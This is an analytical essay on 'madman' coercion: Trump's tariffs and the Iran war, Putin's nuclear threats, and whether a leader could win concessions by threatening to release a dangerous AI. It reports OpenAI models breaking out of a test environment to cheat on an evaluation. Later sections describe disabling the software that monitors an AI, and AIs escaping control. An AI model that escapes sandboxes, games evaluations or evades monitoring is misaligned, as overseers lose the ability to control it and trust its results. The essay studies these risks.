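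Real disputes also involve leaders whose judgment is poor, and the strategic errors that McManus and colleagues warned of would lower the average results for everyone with a similar reputation. A calculating leader who only pretended to be mad might do better than the statistics suggest, and if his act is convincing, the surveys may better predict how he would do. The newspaper counts behind the statistics also group fanatics and bunglers together. If Campbell-Seremetis is right that the two affect willingness to concede differently, the bunglers' losses could hide some gains by the fanatics.

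Campbell-Seremetis argues that surveys probably understate the real effect, because a belief held for years should matter more than an article read in a few minutes. This is plausible for the public but less clear for officials, who have more information and would have to answer for a war. He also expects officials and the public to shift in the same direction when they come to think a leader is irrational, even if they start from different positions. That is a reasonable guess, but a small shift in opinion may not change a government's decision.

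Most of the experimental support for the theory concerns crises in which a leader has already made a threat or a demand, while the clearest harm in the dispute statistics comes earlier, when other states decide whether to challenge a leader at all. A leader seen as mad could therefore gain slightly more from each crisis than one seen as sane and still end up worse off, because he would face many more crises.

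## Trump and Putin as recent tests

Nixon hid his madman strategy from the public, but Donald Trump has openly praised unpredictability since his first campaign for president. Vladimir Putin has repeatedly made nuclear threats since he invaded Ukraine in 2022. The archives on both men are closed, so the evidence is mostly what they demanded and what they got.

### The case for unpredictability

James Boys, a research fellow at University College London, defends Trump's approach in *Trump walks a fine line between madness and the madman theory* (Washington Examiner, 2026). He thinks Trump may be a sane leader who does openly and regularly what Nixon did selectively and in secret. He credits the approach with the agreement that replaced NAFTA, new trade terms with Japan and South Korea, and higher defense spending by NATO allies. His *US grand strategy and the Madman Theory* traces calculated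 unpredictability from Nixon to Trump and treats it as a usable tool that carries dangers.

This defense requires only that foreign governments can't be sure Trump is bluffing, even if they think he is sane. Boys points out that Trump has often carried out his threats. He put tariffs on allies, bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and withheld support from Ukraine while he sought access to its minerals. The arithmetic of critical risk supports Boys's argument. If a government would lose 2 by conceding and 100 if punished, a 2% chance that Trump means the threat is enough to justify conceding. A president who might do almost anything could therefore win many small concessions.

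Allied defense spending is probably the largest item on Boys's list. NATO's European members and Canada spent 1.43% of their combined GDP on defense in 2014 and 2.02% in 2024. Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 and its invasion of Ukraine in 2022 explain much of this increase, which began before Trump took office. But in June 2025 the alliance set a target of 5% by 2035, the figure Trump had demanded, and it probably would not have done so without him.

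Trump threatened that he might not defend allies, and their doubts about his promises made the threat stronger. A government that no longer trusts American protection has to buy more weapons, which is what he wanted. This commitment problem usually hurts a leader who seems mad, but here it pushed allies to comply. It may also lead them to manage without the United States.

Boys himself expects opponents to call Trump's bluff as they become familiar with his methods, and he worries that one might believe a threat and strike first. His argument also contains a tension, because he says Trump was carrying out "deeply held policy stances" embraced for decades. Trump has favored tariffs since the 1980s. If other governments believe his tariff threats for that reason, he has gained a reputation for extreme preferences on trade without having to feign them.

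### Three ways to fail

Seitz and Talmadge argue that madman tactics usually fail because the target misses the signal, doesn't believe it, or doesn't think complying will keep it safe. Targets miss signals more often than leaders expect. During the Berlin crisis, Khrushchev moved medium-range missiles to bases near the city, and American intelligence understood the full extent of the deployment only much later.

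Adversaries may disbelieve a leader's threats because leaders acquire reputations early and can't change them overnight to seem mad, and because advisers and allies tend to soften the threats. In 1950 President Truman said that he had not ruled out using nuclear weapons in Korea. The British prime minister, Clement Attlee, was in Washington four days later, and Truman eventually promised him not to launch a nuclear strike without consulting Britain.

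Even a target that believes the threat may refuse if it expects more demands afterwards, which is the commitment problem again. Solving one of the three problems can also make another worse. A precise demand with a clear deadline is easy to understand and makes it clear how the target can stay safe, but it makes the leader seem sane. Ordinary threats often fail too, and Seitz and Talmadge don't systematically compare them with madman threats, so their evidence is weaker on how much madness adds to the failure rate.

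### Telling everyone about it

McManus argues that Trump undermined the strategy by talking about it, because a leader who calls his madness a tactic gives others reason to doubt it. In October 2024, for instance, Trump told the *Wall Street Journal*'s editorial board that China's leader, Xi Jinping, would not provoke him over Taiwan because Xi knew he was crazy.

Bayes' rule gives a rough sense of how much less believable a leader's recklessness becomes when he calls it a tactic. Suppose a government thinks there is a 30% chance that a leader is truly reckless. If 10% of reckless leaders and 60% of calculating ones would call their recklessness a tactic, hearing him say it should lower the government's estimate to about 7%. The effect would be smaller for a leader who had already carried out several alarming threats.

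Publicity does less harm to a leader who only wants to conceal his plans. In April 2025 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the administration's tariff policy "strategic uncertainty", meaning the other side would not know where the United States would end up. Most negotiators hide their final position, and everyone knows they do. But Latham (2026), in *Trump’s erratic, chaotic shifts in strategy follow a long tradition*, argues that unpredictability loses its coercive force once people expect it. Latham's examples include Trump's threats over Greenland, which strained NATO without making Denmark comply.

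### The "crazy guy" and South Korea

The clearest evidence that Trump has used a madman strategy on purpose comes from a trade dispute. In September 2017 he wanted better terms in the US free trade agreement with South Korea. Axios reported that when his trade representative, Robert Lighthizer, proposed telling the Koreans they had 30 days, Trump told him to say instead that "this guy's so crazy he could pull out any minute". Axios published this on October 1, while Trump was still using the tactic, so South Korean officials could read about it.

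A year later, South Korea signed a revised agreement that let the United States keep a 25% tariff on pickup trucks until 2041, twenty years longer than planned, and doubled the number of cars that each American manufacturer could sell in Korea under American safety rules. These concessions were small, because no Korean company was exporting pickups to the United States and no American manufacturer was close to the old limit on cars. South Korea also accepted a quota on its steel exports in exchange for an exemption from Trump's new steel tariffs.

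The threat to withdraw may have helped, but it may also have been sincere. In *Fear* (2018), the journalist Bob Woodward reports that Trump's economic adviser Gary Cohn took a draft letter ending the agreement off the president's desk to keep him from signing it. The steel tariffs and the need for American protection during the confrontation with North Korea also gave Seoul reasons to settle.

The revised agreement didn't protect South Korea for long. In 2025 Trump threatened it with a 25% tariff, then settled for 15% and a promise of $350 billion in investment. In January 2026 he threatened to go back to 25% because its parliament had been slow to approve the deal. The Supreme Court struck down his emergency tariffs a few weeks later, which removed much of the legal basis for that threat.

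### The tariffs of 2025

On April 2, 2025, Trump announced tariffs of 10% to 50% on goods from nearly every country. A week later, after stocks and bonds had fallen sharply, he suspended the higher rates for most countries and began negotiating. He wanted smaller trade deficits, more investment and easier access to foreign markets, though his priorities among these changed from week to week.

| Trading partner | Highest general rate threatened or imposed | Rate agreed in 2025 | Response |
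|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 10% | 10% | Opened its market further to American beef and ethanol |
| Japan | 25% | 15% | Promised $550 billion in investment |
| European Union | 50% | 15% | Prepared retaliation but held it back; promised $600 billion in investment |
| China | 145% | 30% in a May truce | Retaliated with tariffs of up to 125% and restricted exports of rare earths |

In *Why Trump's Madman Act Doesn't Work* (Lawfare, November 2025), Seitz and Talmadge accept that Britain made concessions but attribute them to American economic strength. The table mostly supports them, since Trump behaved erratically toward everyone and did worst against China, the country most able to hurt American industry. They also expected the tactic to work poorly against the European Union. This is less convincing, because the Union had already accepted a 15% tariff on most of its exports without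 retaliating, perhaps partly because it needed American help for Ukraine.

Economic strength can't be the whole explanation, though, because the American market was just as large under earlier presidents, and none of them won terms like these. Trump was willing to use that strength and impose costs on American consumers that his predecessors would not. His partners had good reason to believe he would do it again, but they also saw his limits. Some people on Wall Street call his behavior TACO, for "Trump Always Chickens Out". Seitz and Talmadge conclude that he was becoming known as reckless but still sensitive to costs.

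The average effective American tariff rose from 2.5% when Trump returned to office to a peak of about 27% in April 2025, and had fallen to 12.1% by July 2026. If higher tariffs were the aim, he has partly succeeded. The promised investments are harder to judge, because they are spread over years and a government can promise them simply to gain time.

### The breakdown with Canada

Canada sends about three-quarters of its exports to the United States, so it should have been among the easiest countries to coerce. In February 2025 Trump threatened a 25% tariff on most Canadian goods, citing migration and fentanyl, although American agents had seized only 43 pounds of the drug at the Canadian border in the previous fiscal year. Canada tried to comply by promising more border enforcement and a "fentanyl czar", and Trump postponed the tariffs for 30 days before imposing them in March. In June Canada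 dropped a tax on digital services so that he would resume talks, but he raised the tariff to 35% in August.

Seitz and Talmadge use Canada to illustrate both unclear aims and missing assurance. Trump had complained about fentanyl and about Canada's defense spending and trade practices, so it wasn't clear which concession would satisfy him. He had also reopened a trade agreement he had negotiated himself, so Canada couldn't be sure he would keep a new one.

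The talks collapsed in August 2026. *It's a Mad World* (Zeitzoff, 2026) describes American demands that ranged from the trucking industry to the status of the French language. Canada walked out, and on August 22 Prime Minister Mark Carney announced retaliatory tariffs, saying his country had been "attacked" by American tariffs of 50%. Five days later Trump announced an order to rename Lake Ontario "Lake America".

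By the end of August, the pressure had brought retaliation instead of a deal, and a Canadian boycott of American goods and travel was still going in November. Canada had more experience of Trump's broken agreements than almost anyone, which fits the commitment problem. But national pride may explain as much of its resistance. Trump had talked of annexing the country, and Carney won the 2025 election by promising to stand up to him. Concessions would have been hard to justify to Canadian voters even if Trump's promises had been reliable.

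### The war with Iran

Trump has carried out more of his threats against Iran than against any other country. In 2018 he withdrew from the agreement that limited Iran's nuclear program, although inspectors had certified that Iran was complying. Seitz and Talmadge wrote in 2020 that this made it hard to see why Tehran would sign anything with him. The United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, during an Israeli campaign that had interrupted negotiations. On February 28, 2026, while talks were again under way, the United States and Israel began a much larger war and killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

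Trump's demands changed as the war went on. Weissert (2026), in *Trump embraces ‘Great Equivocator’ role*, recalls that two of Trump's main aims were to remove Iran's enriched uranium and end its ability to fire ballistic missiles. By June he was suggesting that Iran should keep both. Reopening the Strait of Hormuz, which Iran had closed to much of the world's oil trade after the first attacks, became more urgent.

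The best evidence that his threats worked comes from that month. Trump warned that Tehran would "pay the price" for stalled negotiations, and American aircraft struck Iran two nights in a row, according to AP's *US launches new strikes on Iran* (2026). Iran fired back at Bahrain, Kuwait and Jordan. Within a week, on June 17, Trump signed a memorandum with Iran at Versailles. Arab News' *Can Trump's 'art of the deal' strategy reshape the conflict with Iran?* (2026) describes it as a nonbinding promise to stop fighting, reopen the strait and finish a full agreement within 60 days. A White House spokesman called the deal "the Art of the Deal in practice".

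The bombing may have led Iran to agree sooner, but the United States also lifted its naval blockade in return. Both governments were under economic pressure, Iran because it could not export its oil and Trump because fuel prices were rising before an election. The exchange therefore made sense even if nobody thought Trump was mad.

The memorandum soon fell apart. Within days Iran announced that it had closed the strait again, and Trump repeated his threats to resume attacks (The Straits Times, *US-Iran talks continue amid Hormuz closure and Trump threats*, 2026). Talks in Doha at the start of July returned to matters the two sides had supposedly settled two weeks earlier (The Straits Times, *US, Iran talks conclude in Doha, focused on Strait of Hormuz*, 2026). Iran attacked commercial ships on July 8, and the United States soon restored the blockade. Washington now wanted Iran to promise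 publicly that it would leave ships alone and charge them no tolls (The Straits Times, *US seeks free Strait of Hormuz access from Iran*, 2026).

Reports conflict on how Iranian officials saw Trump. Ynet's *Iran used psychologists to understand Trump during Swiss summit talks* (2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that the Iranian delegation was confused by his statements and sought psychological advice about him. The Yeshiva World's *IRAN’S NEGOTIATING PLAYBOOK* (2026) relays an Israeli analysis that Tehran did not find him unpredictable at all and thought it could exploit weaknesses in his negotiating team. The first account suggests that the Iranians missed his signal, and the second suggests that they didn't believe it. Both are second-hand, and neither gives much prominence to fear of a madman.

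In November Trump claimed progress in talks with Iran while American forces launched new strikes, according to Euronews' *US launches new strikes on Iran as Trump claims progress in talks* (2026). His party had just lost control of Congress, partly because of the war. Salem (2026), in *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge*, took his remarks that week as the clearest sign yet that diplomacy might avert another major round of fighting. On December 1 he said, "We don't think we need an agreement any longer" (Ya Libnan's *Iran vows to break stalemate* (2026)). A few days later he told Fox News that he wanted any deal to last and would otherwise strike Iran again.

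CBS News' *Iran claims more tankers hitting sea mines in Strait of Hormuz* reported that the blockade had turned back 163 ships by December 3. So the United States can hurt Iran, but it has no final nuclear agreement, and Iran still claims control of the strait. ABC News' *Ball in America's court, Araghchi says amid stalled peace talks* (2026) quoted Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, as saying on December 6 that "There is no trust". Seitz and Talmadge's third problem would lead us to expect such distrust, but to keep its hold on the strait, Iran might say the same thing about a president it trusted. Iran's attacks on shipping also gave Washington reason to doubt Iran's promises.

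### Judging a case before it is over

A verdict reached in December 2026 on Trump's tariffs or the Iran war could later prove wrong, in either direction. An observer could have counted the war as a success for Trump on June 18 but would have had to count it as a failure three weeks later. The Sudetenland looked like a triumph for Hitler for less than six months.

Leaders' motives are hard to determine too. Boys concedes that only Trump knows how far he is consciously following the madman theory. Zeitzoff points out that leaders also care about status, grievance and their legacy, which are harder to measure than money or power. Renaming a lake could be a negotiating tactic, a display for supporters or plain spite. If it wasn't meant to win concessions, its failure to win any isn't evidence against the madman strategy.

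Historians can read what Nixon and Kissinger told each other in 1969, and they still disagree about the nuclear alert. Their evidence on Trump consists of leaks, interviews and posts, nearly all from people with a stake in how he looks. They have even less from the governments he threatened, whose private discussions would show whether his apparent madness influenced them.

### Putin's nuclear threats

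Putin's threats had a simpler aim, to keep other countries out of his war. When he invaded Ukraine on February 24, 2022, he warned that anyone who interfered would face consequences they had never seen in their history. Three days later he ordered Russia's nuclear forces onto a special alert. That September, as he prepared to annex four Ukrainian regions, he promised to defend Russian territory by all available means and said he was not bluffing.

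The threats probably helped to keep NATO from fighting. The alliance refused to enforce a no-fly zone over Ukraine, and President Biden said in March 2022 that a direct clash with Russia would be World War III. But Russia has thousands of nuclear warheads, so it would very likely have deterred NATO even under a leader whom everyone thought sane.

Putin also appears to have delayed some weapons for Ukraine. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, explained in July 2022 that the United States was withholding long-range ATACMS missiles partly to avoid heading toward a third world war. Ukraine first received some in October 2023, and Biden let it fire them into Russia a year later. Western governments also refused to send tanks and F-16 fighters before eventually delivering them. The Pentagon's worries about its own stocks and the months needed to train pilots also contributed to the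 delays. The German survey by Wucherpfennig and colleagues suggests that threats could also work by frightening voters, who then restrain their governments.

Putin failed to stop more actions than he deterred. Western governments sent Ukraine most of the weapons they had at first refused, and Finland and Sweden joined NATO. Ukraine recaptured the city of Kherson in November 2022, six weeks after Putin declared it part of Russia forever. When Biden allowed the ATACMS strikes in November 2024, Putin loosened Russia's official conditions for using nuclear weapons. He also fired a new type of missile, without a nuclear warhead, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro, but Ukraine continued its strikes.

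The autumn of 2022 was probably the most dangerous time. In *War* (2024), Woodward reports that American intelligence saw a 50% chance that Putin would use a tactical nuclear weapon if Ukraine trapped his troops around Kherson. That estimate was for one desperate situation and didn't depend on thinking him mad. In October, Biden said publicly that the risk of nuclear "Armageddon" was the highest since the Cuban missile crisis. Five days later he told CNN that Putin was a rational actor who had badly miscalculated.

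## Whether seeming willing to empower dangerous AI would bring leverage

Putin and Trump made threats with missiles, bombers and tariffs, whose effects other governments roughly understand. A leader could instead threaten rivals with a dangerous AI that his own engineers could not reliably control. He would let them believe that, if pressed, he would put it in charge of weapons or AI research, give it access to the country's networks, or race to build a stronger AI without safeguards.

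This pose works only if rivals believe that the leader might not mind a disaster, or that he trusts the AI more than they do. It differs from an automatic device such as Schelling's roulette box because the leader keeps the decision himself, and rivals have to guess how he will make it. The Soviet Union built a roughly similar device, the "dead hand", to help launch its missiles if an attack killed its leaders.

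No leader appears to have sought leverage by seeming willing to empower dangerous AI, and no official or scholar appears to have recommended it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) comes closest to warning of it, suggesting that automated nuclear decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. It also quotes Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", but there Trump was promising victory, not threatening disaster. President Eisenhower did loosen his control of another dangerous technology when he allowed American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons if the Soviets invaded, though he knew this raised the risk of an unintended war. But he kept the decision secret, as *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) points out, so he can't have meant it to frighten Moscow.

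### Why it might work

In Lawfare, Seitz and Talmadge compare the madman to a drunk in a small car who forces a larger one to swerve. A weak state with a dangerous AI might have even more leverage, because the harm it could threaten would not depend on the size of its army. An AI that spread through the internet could damage countries that the state's missiles cannot reach.

Suppose a rival would lose 20 by complying with a demand and 1,000 in an AI catastrophe. If complying would make it safe, its critical risk is just 2%. But a catastrophe happens only if the leader releases the AI and the release goes badly. If the rival thinks a release has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, it should comply once it thinks the leader is more than 20% likely to release the AI.

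Outsiders also can't easily check what the AI can do. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that even its makers' tests measure its abilities poorly. A leader might therefore bluff about what his AI can do as well as about his willingness to unleash it. Nixon had to put real bombers in the air in 1969, whereas a leader with a guarded data center could claim almost anything about what was running inside it. But a rival may also dismiss a true warning as bluster.

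Posing as willing to release dangerous AI can win a leader a concession only if the rival believes that the AI is dangerous and that the leader is reckless enough to release it. The rival must also expect to be safe if it complies, and it must have no easy way to destroy the AI first. Finally, the leader's own side must tolerate what he is doing.

### Fear of the machine

Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, as science fiction, because nobody has experienced it. They think this complacency may reduce the risk of a preventive war. It would also make the threat ineffective, since a government won't make concessions to avoid a danger it doesn't believe in.

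That may be changing. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, to cheat on an evaluation. *We're all going to die?* (Gunitsky, 2026) reports that by September, China's state security minister had written that American AI posed serious risks to Chinese infrastructure, and China's internet regulator had warned about advanced models escaping. Chinese officials have an interest in criticizing American technology, so these statements are weak evidence of what they would concede out of fear.

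A rival could also fear an AI far less capable than a superintelligence. An AI that makes serious mistakes would be frightening in command of missiles even if it had no aims of its own. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care*, relays a CNN report about an American military analyst who used a language model to write an intelligence report that spring. The intelligence report wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program, and American forces quickly prepared to intercept the ship.

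How much fear is enough depends on numbers that nobody knows. Gunitsky collects estimates from prominent AI researchers and executives that put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%, and he treats them as degrees of personal confidence because there are no past cases to count. In the example above, a rival that puts the chance of catastrophe after a release at 10% might well give in. A rival that puts it at 1% should refuse to give up 20, because it would lose only 10 on average even if a release were certain.

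### A leader who thinks the AI is safe

Disagreement about AI risk makes the threat easier to believe. A leader who thinks his AI is safe is not bluffing when he says he will put it in charge of his air defenses, and he doesn't need to seem mad. Some serious people favor faster AI development. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) includes a paper by political scientist Sarah Kreps on how it could make relations between the great powers more stable.

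But an optimist has nearly as much reason to release the AI after his rival complies. Suppose the rival thinks he is 90% likely to release it if refused and 80% likely if obeyed, and again puts the chance of catastrophe after a release at 10%. The rival's average loss is then 90 if it resists and about 98 if it complies, so it does better to refuse even though it is terrified. If the rival instead shares the leader's optimism, it expects a release to strengthen a competitor rather than cause a catastrophe.

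A leader who privately thinks the AI dangerous has the opposite problem. He would gladly keep it contained in return for a concession, but he has to convince others that he would ever release it. He would probably do best to present the AI as a last resort over one issue, such as the survival of his government or a disputed province. This resembles the extreme preferences on a single issue that McManus considers most useful to a leader.

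A leader who pretended to be willing to unleash dangerous AI would have to keep up the act under close scrutiny. Fortune points out that signals traveled slowly and through narrow channels during the Cold War, so a leader could seem possibly unhinged without commentators immediately analyzing his behavior. Today, observers could easily find a leader's earlier speeches on AI safety and his government's contracts and regulations.

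### What complying would buy

The secrecy that helps a leader exaggerate what his AI can do also makes his promises hard to trust. After a rival gives in, the leader still has the AI, and the rival can't see whether he is keeping it contained or preparing to use it to demand more. This is the commitment problem again, but inspection is less feasible than it was at Yongbyon, where inspectors could watch a reactor.

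A leader also cannot make promises on the AI's behalf. Gunitsky argues that states can deter each other because each has cities and people to lose, whereas an AI pursuing its own goals has no territory or population to threaten. Once the AI was released, neither government could bargain with it, and the leader could no longer use its release as a threat.

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager 2022) contains the closest formal model of getting a racer to hold back in exchange for benefits, and it doesn't involve madness. The state that is behind agrees not to pursue one risky technology, and the state that is ahead shares other discoveries in return. The pact can be self-enforcing, so neither side has to rely on the other's good character. When the rewards for leading are high, though, it works only for some sizes of the gap between the two states. A weaker state might get more from such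 a deal than from acting mad, much as North Korea received fuel oil while it was limiting its nuclear program.

### The leader's own side

Schwartz found in experiments that Americans dislike leaders who seem mad, and an American president who hinted at freeing a dangerous AI would face an already frightened public. Biddle describes a bill in Congress that would require an emergency "kill switch" for AI systems and a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders to halt AI development. Foreign governments could read these as signs that other Americans would stop the president.

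A dictator faces fewer obstacles of this kind, but he might find it harder to make anyone believe him. Gunitsky compares controlling an AI with controlling an army. Rulers who fear a coup promote loyal officers over able ones and divide up the command, even though this weakens the army. A ruler who doesn't trust his own generals is unlikely to hand his forces to a machine that nobody can control. He might do it if he were about to lose power anyway, so rivals would have to judge how close he was to losing it.

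### The proposal to sabotage dangerous AI projects

A rival that believes the threat can also try to destroy the AI. In 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argued that states would do this to any project that seemed to endanger them. A state that races for dominance might lose control of its AI, which would threaten everyone, or it might succeed and could then overpower its rivals. Either way, the rivals have reason to sabotage the project, and if every state expects this, each should hold back. The three called this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

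The idea of attacking AI projects predates MAIM. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), notes that the institute's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky called in 2023 for an international moratorium whose members would be willing to bomb a rogue data center. MAIM relies on threats between rivals instead of a treaty. Its supporters still want rivals to cooperate in some ways, including by letting each other monitor their projects and by building data centers far enough from cities that an attack would not kill civilians.

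Critics doubt several parts of this. MIRI points out that it requires rivals to recognize a stage of AI progress at which an attack would still prevent smarter-than-human AI. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that rivals can't reliably observe such progress. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* asks whether a small lead in AI could grow into a decisive one. If China always stayed nearly level with the United States, it would have much less to fear and less reason to attack. Wildeford is also skeptical, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

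*Against racing to AGI* (2025), an earlier paper by two of Rendall's co-authors, adds that MAIM can slow development without escalation only if the main parties share some basic beliefs about AI. MAIM might also encourage governments to build AIs hostile to foreigners, which could make the systems harder to control, though governments might build such AIs even without MAIM.

A leader who wanted to pose could take comfort in most of these objections, since they suggest that sabotage is difficult. But the difficulty of observing a project's progress would protect him less than it protects a quiet project, because a rival doesn't need to detect a secret milestone if he is boasting about it. A rival that can't tell how close he is to a release also has a reason to attack early.

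Seeming willing to unleash dangerous AI would also make it easier for rivals to justify an attack. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something apparently harmless. A data center looks harmless until its owner threatens the world with it. Three RAND researchers have called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies that sabotage is self-defense against an aggressive bid for total dominance. That reply would be much more persuasive if the leader being threatened with sabotage had openly threatened to release a dangerous AI.

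A rival that thinks the AI is harmless will neither make concessions nor attack. As the rival becomes more afraid, both options look better, and its choice depends mostly on how hard the AI is to destroy.

### Whether rivals yield or cut safety too

Threatening to race ahead without safeguards could also make the rival race harder. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, and its AI works properly with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 for building a working AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival builds a working AI. Here *e* measures enmity, from 0 for a team that doesn't care who wins to 1 for a team that thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

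Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the best team is 0.3 ahead of the second. The second team can overtake by setting its safety more than 0.3 below the front-runner's. To deter this, the front-runner has to lower its own safety to 0.3/*e*, where *e* is the level of enmity. With an enmity of 0.5, it chooses a safety of 0.6, so the chance of disaster is 40%. With an enmity of 1, it chooses 0.3, and the chance of disaster rises to 70%.

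Only the second team's enmity matters in this calculation, so a leader who was behind and merely seemed to hate losing would make the front-runner more careless but would not make it give up the race.

Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmity above 1, where a team would rather see a disaster than a rival's success. A convincing madman would be in this range. Extending the example suggests that he still wouldn't win. Even if he took no precautions, he could only draw level with a front-runner whose safety was 0.3, so the front-runner could stay ahead by choosing a slightly lower level. The front-runner would prefer this because it gives an almost 30% chance of a working AI, while letting the madman win would mean certain disaster. However, teams in this model can only choose how carefully to race. They can't offer a rival a trade deal or a province to stop, so the model doesn't show whether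 such an offer would be worth making.

In Stafford and colleagues' model, a state can deploy the technology in each round or wait until it understands the technology better. A more powerful version is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms everyone. A state that is hopelessly behind holds back, and so does one that doesn't much mind losing. The danger comes from a state that hates losing and is just capable enough to have a chance if it cuts corners. The leading state may then take more risks too, to finish the race before the other causes a disaster. This model also assumes that disaster is worse than losing, so it too leaves out the true madman.

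The paper does show that danger can restrain people who are afraid of it. In one of its numerical examples, both states always deploy the most powerful version of the technology when enmity is low and the chance of it causing a disaster is below about 17%. At higher risks, the state that is behind may hold back. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a similar result by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, in which low risk sustains perpetual racing and high risk rules it out. A leader who poses as willing to unleash dangerous AI is trying to convince his rival both that the technology is terrible and that he is reckless. The first belief might therefore slow the rival down, while the second might speed it up.

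Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, doubts that even terrible danger restrains anyone once a race is under way. Suppose being first is worth 50, ruin is a loss of 1,000, and a deployment by either side has a 10% chance of causing ruin. Deploying first is then worth −50, which is 50 minus an expected loss of 100, while letting the other side deploy first is worth −100. The advantage of deploying first is 50, and it would still be 50 if ruin were a loss of a million, because the expected loss is the same either way. Tan contrasts this with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which a large enough risk lets both sides agree to be careful.

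The two models differ mainly on whether the other side will deploy its AI regardless of what its rival does. If it will, holding back gains nothing. A leader who seems certain to release his AI therefore gives his rival the reason to race that Tan describes. To make the rival hold back, he has to seem willing to release it only if the rival does not hold back.

The limited experimental evidence suggests that people respond to recklessness with recklessness. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants took account of their opponent's earlier choices, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. This may not apply to governments, which have more at stake and more time to think than people playing a game.

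Exaggerating the AI's abilities could lead a rival either to race harder or to give up. According to *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (Trager 2024), a state that overestimates its rival may put too much into capability and too little into safety, but one that learns it is far behind may give up. To make a rival give up, the boast would have to be large enough to convince it that it can't catch up, and the rival's spies would have to fail to disprove it.

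### A weak state and a leading AI power

Imagine a weak state without nuclear weapons that has copied a fairly capable AI, and a nuclear-armed power with the best AI in the world. Each demands a concession that would mean a loss of 20 for its rival, and a catastrophe would again mean a total loss of 1,000. The figures are invented and are based on the assumption that an attack would destroy the AI.

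| What the rival believes | Weak state | Leading AI power |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of release if it refuses | 30% | 10% |
| Chance of release if it complies | 5% | 8% |
| Chance that a release ends in catastrophe | 5% | 30% |
| Average loss from refusing | 15 | 30 |
| Average loss from complying | 22 | 44 |
| Loss from attacking the AI first | 10 | 500 |
| The rival's best choice | Attack | Refuse |

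The weak state's leader seems three times as likely as the leading power's to carry out his threat, and his promise to hold back if the other side complies has some credibility because he has no race to win. But his AI is less frightening, and his country is easy to attack. The leading power is too dangerous to attack, but everyone expects it to keep giving its AI more authority anyway, so its rival would gain very little by complying. The rival refuses and probably speeds up its own program.

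Either leader could do better if one or two of the figures changed. Suppose the weak state had hidden copies of its AI or a few nuclear weapons, so that its rival would lose 100 by attacking, and a release had a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. The rival would then lose 30 on average by refusing and 25 by complying, so it should comply. A state in North Korea's position comes closest to this. But a government that can already deter an attack with nuclear weapons has a threat that everyone understands, and the AI might not add much to it.

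The leading power would succeed if it could cut the chance of release after compliance from 8% to 2%, because its rival would then lose about 26 by complying. It would have to show that it kept its AI under strict control and would loosen that control only if refused. For example, it might let foreign inspectors into its data centers. That would make its promise more believable, but a leader who controlled his AI so carefully would have trouble persuading anyone that he was reckless enough to release it.

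## How the pose could lead to a real release

A leader who threatens nuclear war can put missiles where satellites will see them and still decide for himself whether to fire. *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (Pauly and McDermott, 2023) argues that he keeps this choice even when a crisis seems to be out of control. During the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba without Moscow's permission, and the pilot of another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace. Kennedy and Khrushchev could still choose how to respond, and neither escalated.

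A leader who wants rivals to fear his AI may lose control over whether it is released. To make the threat believable, he might connect the AI to military networks, switch off some of the software that monitors it, or have engineers prepare it to run without supervision. Each of these is a partial step toward release. Nobody knows exactly when the operators would lose the ability to stop the AI, so he could pass that point while he still thinks he is bluffing, and there might be no later chance to hold back.

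Giving up control may also make a threat more effective. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, asked British members of parliament and two samples of the British public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and was warning NATO not to help. Some read a vague warning. Others read an explicit nuclear threat, which either Russia's leaders or an automated launch system would carry out. Both kinds of explicit threat were more credible and effective than the vague warning. All three surveys also gave some sign that automation strengthened a threat, though the results were inconsistent. In theory, automation does this because a computer won't hold back from a suicidal launch unless it is programmed to.

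The imaginary launch system was more like Schelling's roulette box than a dangerous AI, and the participants risked nothing by standing firm. But if rivals respond more to a threat when the leader has really given up some control, a leader who starts by posing has a reason to keep giving up a little more.

### Losing control of a display

The simplest path to a release is an accident. A leader might let his AI run part of an air defense exercise, or break into a rival's network to prove it can, within limits his engineers think are safe. Nixon's 1969 alert put armed bombers in the air and led to a near-accident with one of them.

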